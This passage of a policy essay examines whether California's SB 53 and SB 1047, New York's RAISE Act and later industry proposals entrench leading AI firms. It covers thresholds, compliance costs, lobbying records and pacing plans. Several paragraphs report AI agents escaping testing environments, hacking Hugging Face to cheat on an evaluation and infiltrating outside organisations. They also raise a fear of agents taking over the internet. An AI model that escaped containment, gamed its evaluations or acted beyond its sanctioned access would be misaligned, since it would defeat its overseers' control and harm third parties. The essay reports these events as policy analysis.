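In August 2026 Sacks repeated his accusation on the All-In podcast, as Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on X that the company tries to make proposals that slow down frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. He cited SB 53 and SB 1047, which he said "completely exempt any company below a certain amount of revenue or model training costs". He put the threshold at $500 million for SB 53 and at a lower amount for SB 1047,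 to which he said Anthropic had objected.

This is wrong for SB 53. A company with less than $500 million in revenue is exempt from the heavier duties, but if it has trained a model above the computing threshold, it must still publish the transparency report, report incidents, avoid misleading statements and protect whistleblowers. Calder is below Amodei's line, and the law covers it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, makes the same point about the transparency reports. Only companies whose models are all below 10²⁶ operations are completely exempt, and these could include a retailer with $100 billion in revenue.

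Amodei was more accurate about SB 1047. A company that spent less than $100 million on training a model would have had no duties as its developer. But he compared a training cost ($100 million) with a revenue figure ($500 million). SB 1047 had no revenue test, so a start-up that spent heavily on training before it earned anything would not have been exempt. A company below the training-cost threshold could also still have had duties if it fine-tuned a covered model on a very large scale or operated a large enough computing cluster.

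His error about SB 53 matters less in practice than it might seem, because the statute's civil penalty applies only to large developers. If Calder never published its report, the attorney general could not fine it under this provision. An employee who suffered retaliation for whistleblowing could still sue Calder and recover legal fees. The text of New York's RAISE bill also limits its fines to large developers, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists them among the provisions that apply to every frontier developer.

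The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) puts the claim more cautiously, stating that neither law is "scoped to apply to small developers". That is fair if "small" has its ordinary meaning, since, as O'Keefe and Frazier note, any firm able to buy this much computing power must be well capitalised. Amodei, whose company has an obvious interest in the answer, could have said that SB 53 does not cover most companies and requires little of challengers below $500 million. The statute supports that claim, which is enough to rebut the charge that the law was built to burden start-ups.

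### What compliance costs and how many companies pay

Few people have tried to estimate how much work compliance would take. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) estimated that a frontier developer would need 1,070 to 2,810 hours to comply with the RAISE Act in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. The article was published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, and does not name a specific funder. Rinehart opposed the bill, so he had no reason to understate the burden.

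He asked several leading chatbots to read the bill and estimate the hours. He treated the wide spread in their answers as a sign that the law could be unpredictable, but it may equally reflect how little information the chatbots had. He also used an earlier draft, which included the audits that New York has since dropped, so his estimate is probably too high for the present law, if it is useful at all.

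Still, the estimate gives a sense of scale. According to AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?*, economists who assessed a set of California privacy rules used an average wage of $56.40 an hour for compliance work. At that rate, Rinehart's first-year range comes to about $60,000 to $158,000. AI safety specialists cost far more, but even at $500 an hour the upper figure is $1.4 million. That is less than 0.3 percent of revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties, and less than 1 percent of Calder's training bill. An estimate in hours leaves out some things a developer may care about more, such as a delayed release or a disclosure that helps a competitor.

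The fee that New York charges large developers to fund its new oversight office could matter more than the paperwork. Developers must pay "pro rata shares" of the office's costs, but the bill does not specify what the shares are proportional to. If the office costs $8 million a year and eight companies pay, equal shares would be $1 million each, which is trivial for Google but noticeable for a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue. If shares were based on revenue, that company would pay very little. The regulator's choice between these methods will affect competition more than most of the statute's wording.

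Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The estimate appears to count only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a few more may be in Calder's position. New York will have to publish a list of the large developers that file with it, which should replace such estimates. Either way, these laws cover far fewer companies than other technology laws do. California's consumer privacy law, for example, applies to tens of thousands of businesses, and O'Keefe and Frazier cite an official estimate of $55 billion for the initial cost of complying with it.

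### Growing firms, cheaper computing and later amendments

The critics' stronger objections concern what happens as a company grows. Brookings reports a worry that the thresholds create a cliff, which might tempt developers to stay just below 10²⁶ operations or arrange their business to stay under the revenue threshold. The legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law adds less to their costs than to a newcomer's. The same advantage helped incumbents in the worked example.

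But the jump in cost at the threshold is small compared with the other sums involved. Suppose the full duties cost $2 million a year, more than Rinehart's highest figure at a generous wage, and a new laboratory thinks it has a one in ten chance of ever reaching $500 million in revenue. The expected cost is then $200,000 a year, starting several years from now, for a company about to spend $150 million on training. That is very unlikely to change its decision. A company with $480 million in revenue also wouldn't turn away $50 million in sales to save $2 million, unless its profit margins were very thin.

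As computing gets cheaper, the threshold of 10²⁶ operations will cover less wealthy developers. If the price halved every two and a half years, a training run that cost $100 million in 2023 would cost $25 million in 2028. O'Keefe and Frazier explain that SB 1047 avoided this problem by also requiring a minimum training cost. SB 53 has no such minimum, but because of its revenue test, most of the additional developers it covers will have only the lighter duties. The threshold also misses companies that reach the frontier with less computing power, which is good for efficient challengers but less good for safety.

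AI may reduce the cost of compliance. O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over regulation, expect AI systems to do much of the work, including safety tests, transparency reports and correspondence with regulators. They propose that some rules take effect only when AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply, which would weaken the advantage that large firms get from their legal departments. But frontier developers may have the best systems for this first, which could give them lower costs than everyone else for a while.

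Some critics fear that a legislature will start with a high threshold and lower it once the law is in place. They can point to SB 53's finding that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year. It can only recommend changes, and it is instructed to keep the heavier duties aimed at "well-resourced" developers, so it could recommend either raising or lowering the threshold. SB 1047 would have let an agency change the computing threshold, but only new legislation could have changed the $100 million floor, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed.

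So far, revisions have narrowed the laws' coverage or requirements. The first RAISE Act defined large developers as those that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, and the amendments replaced this with a threshold of $500 million in revenue. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final law does not. But New York's regulator has broad power to write rules and may consider additional reporting requirements, so large developers there are less certain about their future duties than about whether the law covers them.

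### Developers who modify open-weight models

Briar's exemption depends on a reading of SB 53 that some lawyers might dispute. The law's definition of a frontier model counts the computing power used in the original training run plus any later fine-tuning. If Briar had started from an open-weight model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, its modified version might count as a frontier model too. The New York law has the same definition, so Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether that law applies to them.

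But the definition of a frontier developer supports a narrower reading. It refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and Briar itself used only 6 × 10²⁰ operations. Davis Wright Tremaine advises that the law does not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, but the firm's list does not mention fine-tuning. The narrow reading seems better, because the broad one would make thousands of small businesses frontier developers, while the statute's findings mention "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A sentence in the definition could have settled this, as SB 1047's separate threshold for fine-tuning did.

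Even the broad reading would give incumbent AI developers little advantage over Briar, which would have to publish a short report but would face no civil penalty if it didn't. A bank with $10 billion in revenue that fine-tuned the same model would face a heavier burden, because it would count as a large frontier developer and need a full safety framework. That might push some banks to buy a finished product from OpenAI or Anthropic instead. Incumbents could more plausibly gain an advantage this way than through any direct burden on start-ups.

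SB 53 is milder than SB 1047 for developers who release open-weight models. Under SB 53, making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it, so the original developer must publish a transparency report. SB 1047 would also have required that developer to take reasonable care that modified versions did not cause critical harm. This would have been hard for developers whose models strangers can download and change, and much easier for companies that keep their models on their own servers.

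### When other states pass their own laws

State laws that are each light may still add up to a heavy burden. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a large investor in AI companies, argues in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that state legislatures have proposed more than 1,000 AI laws in a single year, and that some would impose significant costs on developers in other states. *SB 53 FAQs*, a defence of the California bill on the Effective Altruism Forum, concedes that conflicting state rules could drive small developers out of business and lock in today's leaders, but replies that SB 53 applies only to companies worth billions of dollars and imposes nothing on small developers.

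That reply overlooks companies like Calder, but the count of 1,000 bills overstates the problem more, because it includes AI bills of every kind, most of which have nothing to do with training frontier models. New York's safety reporting law has also moved closer to California's. The two laws now share their thresholds and nearly all their definitions, and both let a developer report incidents under an equivalent federal standard that the state regulator has approved.

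A developer has 15 days to report most incidents in California and 72 hours in New York, and only New York requires large developers to disclose their owners. A company can meet both deadlines by reporting everything within 72 hours, so the second law adds much less to its costs than the first. If ten more states copied the same text, the extra work would be mostly filing, but if each state wrote its own definition of a frontier model, the critics would be right, and companies like Calder would bear the heaviest burden relative to their size.

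The laws may also affect exempt companies indirectly. Brookings notes that customers, investors and buyers of start-ups could come to expect safety reports from every company, and that some venture investors worry about the cost to the companies they own. No threshold in a statute can prevent this. Something similar happened under Europe's data protection law, when websites cut back on their smaller vendors, though those websites risked fines themselves.

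### The competitive gap since SB 53 took effect

If SB 53 had protected the leading developers, we might expect their lead to have grown during 2026. A critic could point to Anthropic. Kahn cites a Bloomberg story reporting that the company's annualized revenue in August was more than seven times its level at the end of 2025, just before the law took effect. Kahn also describes a test by university researchers in which AI models had to work out the hidden rules of unfamiliar games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 20 percent of the hardest games, and the other models solved less than 5 percent.

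Neither figure can show whether SB 53 widened or narrowed the gap, since nobody knows what the gap would have been without the law. Kahn links Anthropic's growth partly to strong demand for its coding tools. The models that trailed in the game test included Chinese models and those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which have the same duties as Anthropic. Supplies of advanced chips, research budgets and distillation all affect how quickly a follower catches up, and each probably matters far more than a few thousand hours of paperwork.

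Comparing open-weight models with closed ones would not settle the matter either, because the two groups do not correspond to exempt and covered developers. Meta has released open-weight models, and Brookings counts it among the companies that SB 53 covers. The law has no express territorial limit and might also apply to a Chinese developer, though California would struggle to collect a fine from one. A proper test would compare developers just above a threshold with similar ones just below it, before and after January 2026. With perhaps eight large developers in total, too few companies are near the threshold for that comparison.

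## Which companies supported and opposed the safety laws

Leading AI developers supported safety laws only some of the time between 2023 and 2026, though they should want these laws if the laws protect them. OpenAI called for licensing in 2023, most large developers opposed California's first safety bill in 2024, several accepted milder laws in 2025, and in 2026 some began asking for stricter ones.

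### Licensing in Washington, lobbying in Brussels

Much of the suspicion goes back to 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability, with the power to withdraw the licence of a developer that broke its safety standards. Stigler would have recognised this as a request for control over entry. Altman added that he didn't want to slow down small start-ups or open-source projects, and that the pressure should fall on companies like his own and Google. At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM, another established company, opposed creating a new agency.

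OpenAI behaved differently in Europe, where legislators were already writing a law. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. In a paper it sent to European officials in September 2022, the company argued that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 did not in itself belong in the "high-risk" category, which carried the heaviest duties. A week after his Senate testimony, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat within days.

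A company that wanted high barriers to entry should have welcomed the high-risk label, since it would have applied to every competitor too. OpenAI's conduct in Brussels looks more like an attempt to keep its own costs down. This does not strictly contradict Altman's call for licences, because he proposed them only for models above a capability threshold, while the European dispute was about products already on sale. But OpenAI risked little by calling for a licence when Congress was nowhere near passing a law.

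### SB 1047 divided the industry

California's SB 1047 was a better test because it had a real chance of becoming law. The state Senate approved it 32–1 in May 2024. Advocacy groups sponsored the bill, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

Google told legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", as The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports. Meta objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and to a requirement to meet testing standards that did not yet exist, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta had gone further than its large competitors in letting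 anyone download its models, so it had the most to fear from being held responsible for what strangers did with them. Microsoft told KQED that it had taken no position and would prefer a federal law.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter of 21 August to its author, Senator Scott Wiener. The company argued that the federal government is better equipped to handle frontier AI's effects on national security, and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI's main complaint was about which government should act. It suggested that states concentrate on matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Rules on hiring would fall mainly on employers and their software vendors.

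On the same day Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", adding that it was not certain of this. In July it had offered support only if the legislature amended the bill. Wiener then proposed major amendments in response to Anthropic and others, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California AI Legislation*. These dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred. Anthropic still objected to the short deadlines for reporting incidents and to whistleblower protections that it thought people could abuse.

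A critic could find evidence of self-interest in this letter. Anthropic said the burden was feasible "for companies like ours", and noted that it, Google and OpenAI already had policies much like the safety protocols the bill required. That resembles Salop and Scheffman's example of a product standard that the dominant firm already meets. But most of the changes Anthropic sought would have made compliance easier for every covered developer, including those trying to catch up. A company hoping to burden its rivals would be unlikely to ask for this, unless it thought the original bill too burdensome for itself as well.

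Elon Musk also backed the bill, writing in a post reprinted by Fortune (2024) that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass it. His company xAI was about a year old and trying to catch up with OpenAI, so a simple capture theory would predict that he would oppose the bill. He was also suing OpenAI at the time and may have been glad to see it regulated. Fourteen months later he endorsed Sacks's accusation against Anthropic, which had just supported a far milder bill than the one Musk had backed.

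Start-up investors made the capture argument most directly. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which by its own count had invested in nearly 100 AI developers, wrote that large companies have "armies of lawyers" and that the bill would handicap entrepreneurs "to the benefit of big tech". In the same letter, the firm cited concerns from "nearly every major developer and investor" in AI. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, which is hard to explain if big technology companies stood to benefit from it.

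Both claims can be true if the bill would have hurt all companies, but small ones more. Large firms would then have had no reason to lobby for it, like the nine firms in the worked example that had all paid to enter. Harm to start-ups would be a serious objection to the bill, but it wouldn't show that incumbents wanted it.

Andreessen Horowitz supported its claim about start-ups with weak evidence. It asserted that even early-stage AI companies routinely spend more than $100 million on training, but its examples were companies that had *raised* that much from investors. It also complained that the bill covered fine-tuning no matter how little it cost, but this was no longer true of the final version.

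Some opponents had little in common with the large developers. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), all known for open-source work, supported the bill's goals but warned that it could harm the open-source community. The incubator Y Combinator circulated a letter against the bill, which more than 130 start-up founders signed. Chamber of Progress, a trade association that opposed the bill, claimed in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that it would give "the largest players in tech" an unfair advantage.

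Liability may explain why the largest companies were so hostile. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice told The Markup that tech firms were worried because "liability is alien to tech". Paperwork costs a large company little relative to its revenue, but a lawsuit over a catastrophe could cost far more. A developer with hundreds of millions of users also has more chances to cause harm than a small one, and more money for a plaintiff to pursue.

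### SB 53 and the RAISE Act met less resistance

While SB 53 was before the legislature, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked Newsom to give developers another way to comply. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The code is a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI had announced that it would sign the code and had already agreed to let a federal centre evaluate its models, so under this proposal it could have met California's rules with almost no extra work.

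Of the companies' requests in 2025, this one comes closest to the version of the worked example in which incumbents can comply more cheaply than newcomers. It would also have divided the incumbents, since Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole European code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and Meta refused to sign. But Lehane also asked California to exempt smaller developers from rules that larger companies could bear more easily, and an exempt newcomer would not have needed OpenAI's proposed shortcut.

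Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025. Nolan reports that it was the only major AI lab to do so. Anthropic said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and other developers already followed, and would stop companies from cutting back on safety disclosures to compete. Dario Amodei told KQED that the company did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition".

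Anthropic also wanted the law to go further. It warned that the threshold of 10²⁶ operations might miss some powerful models, and called for regulators to be able to update the rules. A lower threshold would bring in developers with smaller computing budgets, so there is more reason to suspect self-interest in this request than in the endorsement. However, the revenue test would still exempt most of those developers from the heavier duties.

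Anthropic endorsed SB 53 more than three months after the state Senate passed it 37–0 in May, which weakens Sacks's claim that the company was "principally responsible" for the states' activity. Anthropic may have helped with the bill before endorsing it publicly, and Jack Clark said the company was proud to have worked with Wiener, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *California enacts 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures*. But nobody has shown that the bill depended on Anthropic.

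The California Senate Rules Committee's (2025) official list of supporters and opponents, published that September, includes no frontier developers. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, and its supporters included labour unions, the University of California and a few small AI companies such as Elicit, which makes research software. All eight opponents were associations, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce.

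A developer absent from the list was not necessarily neutral. Tech Policy Press notes that trade groups with large developers among their members called on Newsom to veto the bill. After he signed it, Meta called it "a positive step", and OpenAI said it could "live with it", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

OpenAI has since described its record more favorably than press accounts do. In 2026 Lehane wrote that the company "has supported" both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that it lobbied against SB 53. Other press accounts agree only that OpenAI did not oppose the bill publicly, so "accepted" would be more accurate than "supported".

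After New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, Clark wrote that Anthropic had no official position but worried that such a broad bill might hurt smaller companies. Anjney Midha, then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called the bill "stupid". Nathan Calvin of Encode, formerly Encode Justice, said in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* that OpenAI had successfully pressed Governor Hochul to weaken the bill by bringing it closer to California's. Calvin has a stake in the matter, since Encode sponsored SB 53 and OpenAI had subpoenaed him over his work on it. But Lehane told the same reporter that OpenAI's lobbyists had been particularly successful in shaping both the California and New York laws through the governors. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one company had an outsized influence. Hochul signed the Act in December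 2025 after agreeing on the changes, and both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed it.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Lobbied against it without opposing it publicly, accepted it after passage, asked for a stricter version in August 2026 | Pressed for a text closer to California's, then welcomed it |
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then gave cautious approval | Endorsed it shortly before the final vote | No official position at first, then welcomed the amended version |
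| Google | Opposed | Not on the official lists | Unclear |
| Meta | Opposed | No public opposition, called it "a positive step" after signing | Unclear |
| Microsoft | No position, preferred a federal law | Not on the official lists | Unclear |
| xAI | Musk supported it | Not on the official lists | Unclear |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Praised some provisions but criticised the law | A partner attacked the first version |

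Through 2025, the companies became more supportive as the laws became milder. If they were trying to keep out newcomers, we would expect the opposite. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, the bill that would have been hardest on a well-funded newcomer such as the hypothetical Calder. OpenAI and Meta later accepted laws that mostly spare such a company.

The companies' opposition does not rule out every kind of capture. A company that expects some law to pass can try to make it as light as possible. Lehane told Politico that California and New York were going to regulate anyway, and that the question had been "what kind" of regulation they would adopt. If he is right about OpenAI's influence, the company got laws it found acceptable by removing burdens from all large developers. That may have left the public somewhat less safe, but it differs from what Sacks alleged.

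### Requests for stricter rules in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI endorsed an Illinois bill, SB 315, that requires independent audits of frontier developers. New York had dropped audits from the RAISE Act months earlier. Calvin had expected OpenAI to lobby for an Illinois law without audits and told Politico that he was pleasantly surprised.

Over five weeks ending in mid-July, the heads of the three leading laboratories each published a plan for permanent oversight of frontier AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares each plan to an existing body. Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an industry-funded standards body like the one that oversees stockbrokers, and Altman wanted an international forum modelled on the nuclear inspectorate. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release. Musk and Microsoft's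 chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised Hassabis's plan.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into another organisation's computers. It also asked for stronger security throughout development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

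The company announced a broader change of position on 9 September. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, and endorsed four California bills:

- SB 813, which would set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks.
- AB 1405, which would register AI auditors and set standards for their independence.
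- SB 1119, which would require age checks, parental controls and independent audits for companion chatbots that children use.
- AB 1864, which would make companies that synthesise genes follow federal screening standards.

Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. All four bills had already passed the legislature and were on their way to Newsom. OpenAI's support could still affect whether he signed them, but it was a smaller commitment than backing a bill at its first committee hearing, when opponents can still block it.

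Only some of the four bills could give OpenAI an advantage. The gene synthesis bill regulates a different industry. The children's bill could more plausibly help OpenAI, because ChatGPT already has protections for teenagers and a small chatbot company might have to build them from scratch. In its letter supporting the children's bill, OpenAI (2026) said the bill builds on safety measures the company had long promoted through its products. Parents may want those measures whichever company benefits.

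### Why the companies may have changed their minds

OpenAI's explanation is that AI became more dangerous, and events support it. In July, two of its models escaped from a secure testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation. Less than a month later, the company said that its upcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Engadget reports that Anthropic's models had also broken out of their testing environments and infiltrated three outside organisations. OpenAI's August request was closely related to the July failure because it concerned what models do before release. But OpenAI had endorsed audits in Illinois two months before the hack, so the hack cannot explain that endorsement.

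The August request is also consistent with a commercial motive. OpenAI said that tighter safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a company that has already paid for safeguards gains if its competitors must pay too. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control systems company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements could become a "moat" around the established developers, especially if California later extended them to more companies. He added that the protections might also be necessary. His own company might benefit from a monitoring requirement.

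Lehane openly wants a single national rule. Lehane (2026) describes a strategy he calls "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, in which states pass laws that mirror one another until Congress adopts the common version. This strategy explains OpenAI's conduct in New York well, but it doesn't explain as well why OpenAI endorsed bills in September that would take California further from New York's text.

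Government intervention may have mattered as much. According to Axios, the federal government twice restricted or delayed access to new models that summer, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A company whose release was delayed by officials improvising a policy may prefer a strict procedure it can plan around. Lehane asked for "a consistent and repeatable approach" in his July essay. Public hostility gave the companies another reason to change, and Lehane told Politico that a government role in safety gives people confidence in the technology. Although OpenAI publicly supports regulation, one of its leaders has helped fund a campaign against the RAISE Act's lead sponsor.

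### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A company's reaction to exemptions would be the best evidence of its motives. If it wants to burden smaller competitors, it should lose interest in a bill that covers only the leading companies. If it is worried about catastrophe, it should still support that bill, or ask to extend it only to rivals whose models are equally dangerous. OpenAI's public position is consistent with concern about catastrophe. Lehane wrote that frontier rules should cover a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and should not become a way to regulate open-weight models. The amendments that OpenAI and Anthropic request in private, particularly on revenue thresholds and distillation, would be better evidence.

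Congress could test whether companies mainly want uniform rules by considering a strict federal law that let states go further. Companies that mainly want a single rule would oppose letting states add to it, while those that mainly fear their own technology would probably accept it. OpenAI told California in 2024 that it opposed SB 1047 because frontier safety was a federal matter. If Congress considered a bill with the same audits and liability as SB 1047, OpenAI's response would show how much of its objection was to regulation by states.

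Public pressure is harder to isolate, but it should produce a gap between what companies endorse in public and what they ask for in private. Such a gap appeared in 2023, when Time obtained OpenAI's paper on the AI Act through a freedom of information request. Similar requests for the companies' correspondence with the governors of California and New York could help show who asked for which changes in 2025.

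Voluntary spending on safety is limited evidence of a company's motives, because a company that wanted to burden its competitors would also have reason to build safeguards first and ask for the law afterwards. OpenAI paused some of its internal work on Astra until it had stronger security, which suggests real concern but doesn't rule out the other motive.

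## Pre-release approval and agreed slowdowns

SB 53 and the RAISE Act let developers decide whether to release a model, whereas pre-release approval lets a government or licensed body stop the release. Approval raises a stronger capture concern than a reporting duty does, because a company can hire people to write reports, but hiring can't overcome a regulator's refusal or a delay of months.

Suppose Calder, the hypothetical laboratory with $20 million in revenue, trains a new model that should bring in $30 million a month, then waits three months for approval. The wait costs it up to $90 million in sales, while a large developer's full reporting duties might cost about $2 million a year. A large competitor would also have to wait for approval, but it could keep selling its previous model.

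### The airlines that never got a certificate

The Civil Aeronautics Board had this kind of power over American airlines. Stigler used it as an example of control over entry to the trunk routes, the main long-distance ones. A company that wanted to fly between states had to persuade the board that "public convenience and necessity" required its service, and existing airlines could argue that it didn't. A Senate subcommittee that investigated the board in the 1970s found that it had received 79 applications to enter the industry between 1950 and 1974 and approved none. The board did let smaller carriers serve local routes, so it never closed the industry completely.

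Congress ended this control with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, and new airlines soon began flying. They still needed approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which checks whether airlines and aircraft are safe. The board had decided whether the market needed another airline, and existing airlines could always argue that it didn't. When a safety agency decides whether a particular product is too dangerous, a newcomer can respond with test results. Safety approval can still favour incumbents if the tests are expensive or the standard is so vague that officials can apply it unevenly.

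### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, went beyond the disclosure rules the company had supported until then. It proposed giving the federal government the power to block or deter the release of a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations. The rules would address four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and the automation of AI research, which could make the other three worse. Developers would also have to test their models, publish regular risk reports, protect their systems from theft, and have at least one independent evaluator publish a review.

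The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, but only if the developer had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The bank that fine-tunes someone else's model would probably be exempt, because its $10 billion in revenue comes from banking. Calder would be exempt at first, but it has raised $2 billion and could pass the spending threshold long before it earned much. The framework would therefore cover a well-funded challenger earlier than SB 53's heavier duties do, and would give regulators much stronger power over it.

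In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei took the US Federal Aviation Administration as his model and proposed mandatory testing by a government agency or by private bodies that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse a release, but only because of four listed risks, and the law would need protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

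A developer that needs a licence must wait while the regulator decides, whereas a developer subject to a veto can go ahead unless the regulator objects. An understaffed agency would therefore delay every covered company under a licensing system, but hardly any under a veto system. Anthropic's phrase "block or deter" could describe a veto, though the comparison with aircraft suggests something closer to a licence.

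Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body funded by the industry, like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can expel them. A federal agency approves the Authority's rules and hears appeals. Industry funding could pay for better experts than a government salary attracts, but it might give the largest companies the most influence over the budget and the tests. aicentral warns in *The “Safety” Cartel* that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when, and whether, a competitor's model passes it. A challenger would be better protected if it could appeal to a public agency that its competitors do not fund.

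### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

In September, Amodei (2026) went beyond calling for tests before release, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should also improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July without being asked. About 1,200 agents escaped, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. Amodei feared that a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

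Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China. Amodei preferred regulation that covers every American frontier company, since some might refuse to cooperate, but he thought legislation would take too long to rely on alone. He wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the call for a slower pace on the same day.

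Amodei wrote in the essay that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may only have meant that no company should lose by being careful, but the line helps his critics, because someone who suspected a cartel would also expect the leading companies to slow down together and keep their lead.

On 30 November he followed up with Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese account of the essay, describes them in detail:

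1. Developers assess the risks of a new frontier model when they begin training it and when they begin using it internally, as well as for general release. They also disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency or an authorised third party tests and audits the models. The authorities can stop a model's release, internal use or training if it poses an unacceptable risk to society.
3. Embedded evaluators get access like an employee's and check what the company does about safety.
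4. Developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with greatly improved capabilities to make the next generation more capable. The responsible agency can extend the wait.
5. Models that reach a given level of capability must meet matching standards of safety and security. If they don't, the authorities can stop their training or use.

The fourth principle is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds better versions of itself without human involvement. People would have time to study each new model before it helped build another. Anthropic began a smaller version of this, with a 14-day wait that does not apply to safety and security work.

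The June proposal dealt with blocking a model's deployment, but the second and fifth principles would also let officials stop a company from training one. That makes sense if a model can cause harm before release, as OpenAI's did in July. It also makes a mistaken or biased refusal more damaging, because a challenger that can't train its model has nothing to test.

### Sacks's case against approval and coordination

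David Sacks attacked the idea of a new regulator in August, calling it "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences. Kahn quotes his prediction of "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". Sacks added that it would handicap the United States against China because China would not adopt the same limits. He also wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while he and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize".

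Sacks answered the first pacing essay in a post of 13 September, which Townhall reprinted. He told Amodei and Altman to go ahead and slow down. He argued that their two companies had a duopoly at the frontier by market share, revenue growth and capability, and that by their own account their lead was growing. He said they needed nobody's permission, so they should stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also told them to stop asking for an approval process that replaces product liability, and for evaluators to police competitors who aren't at the frontier. He questioned whether those evaluators were independent of Anthropic.

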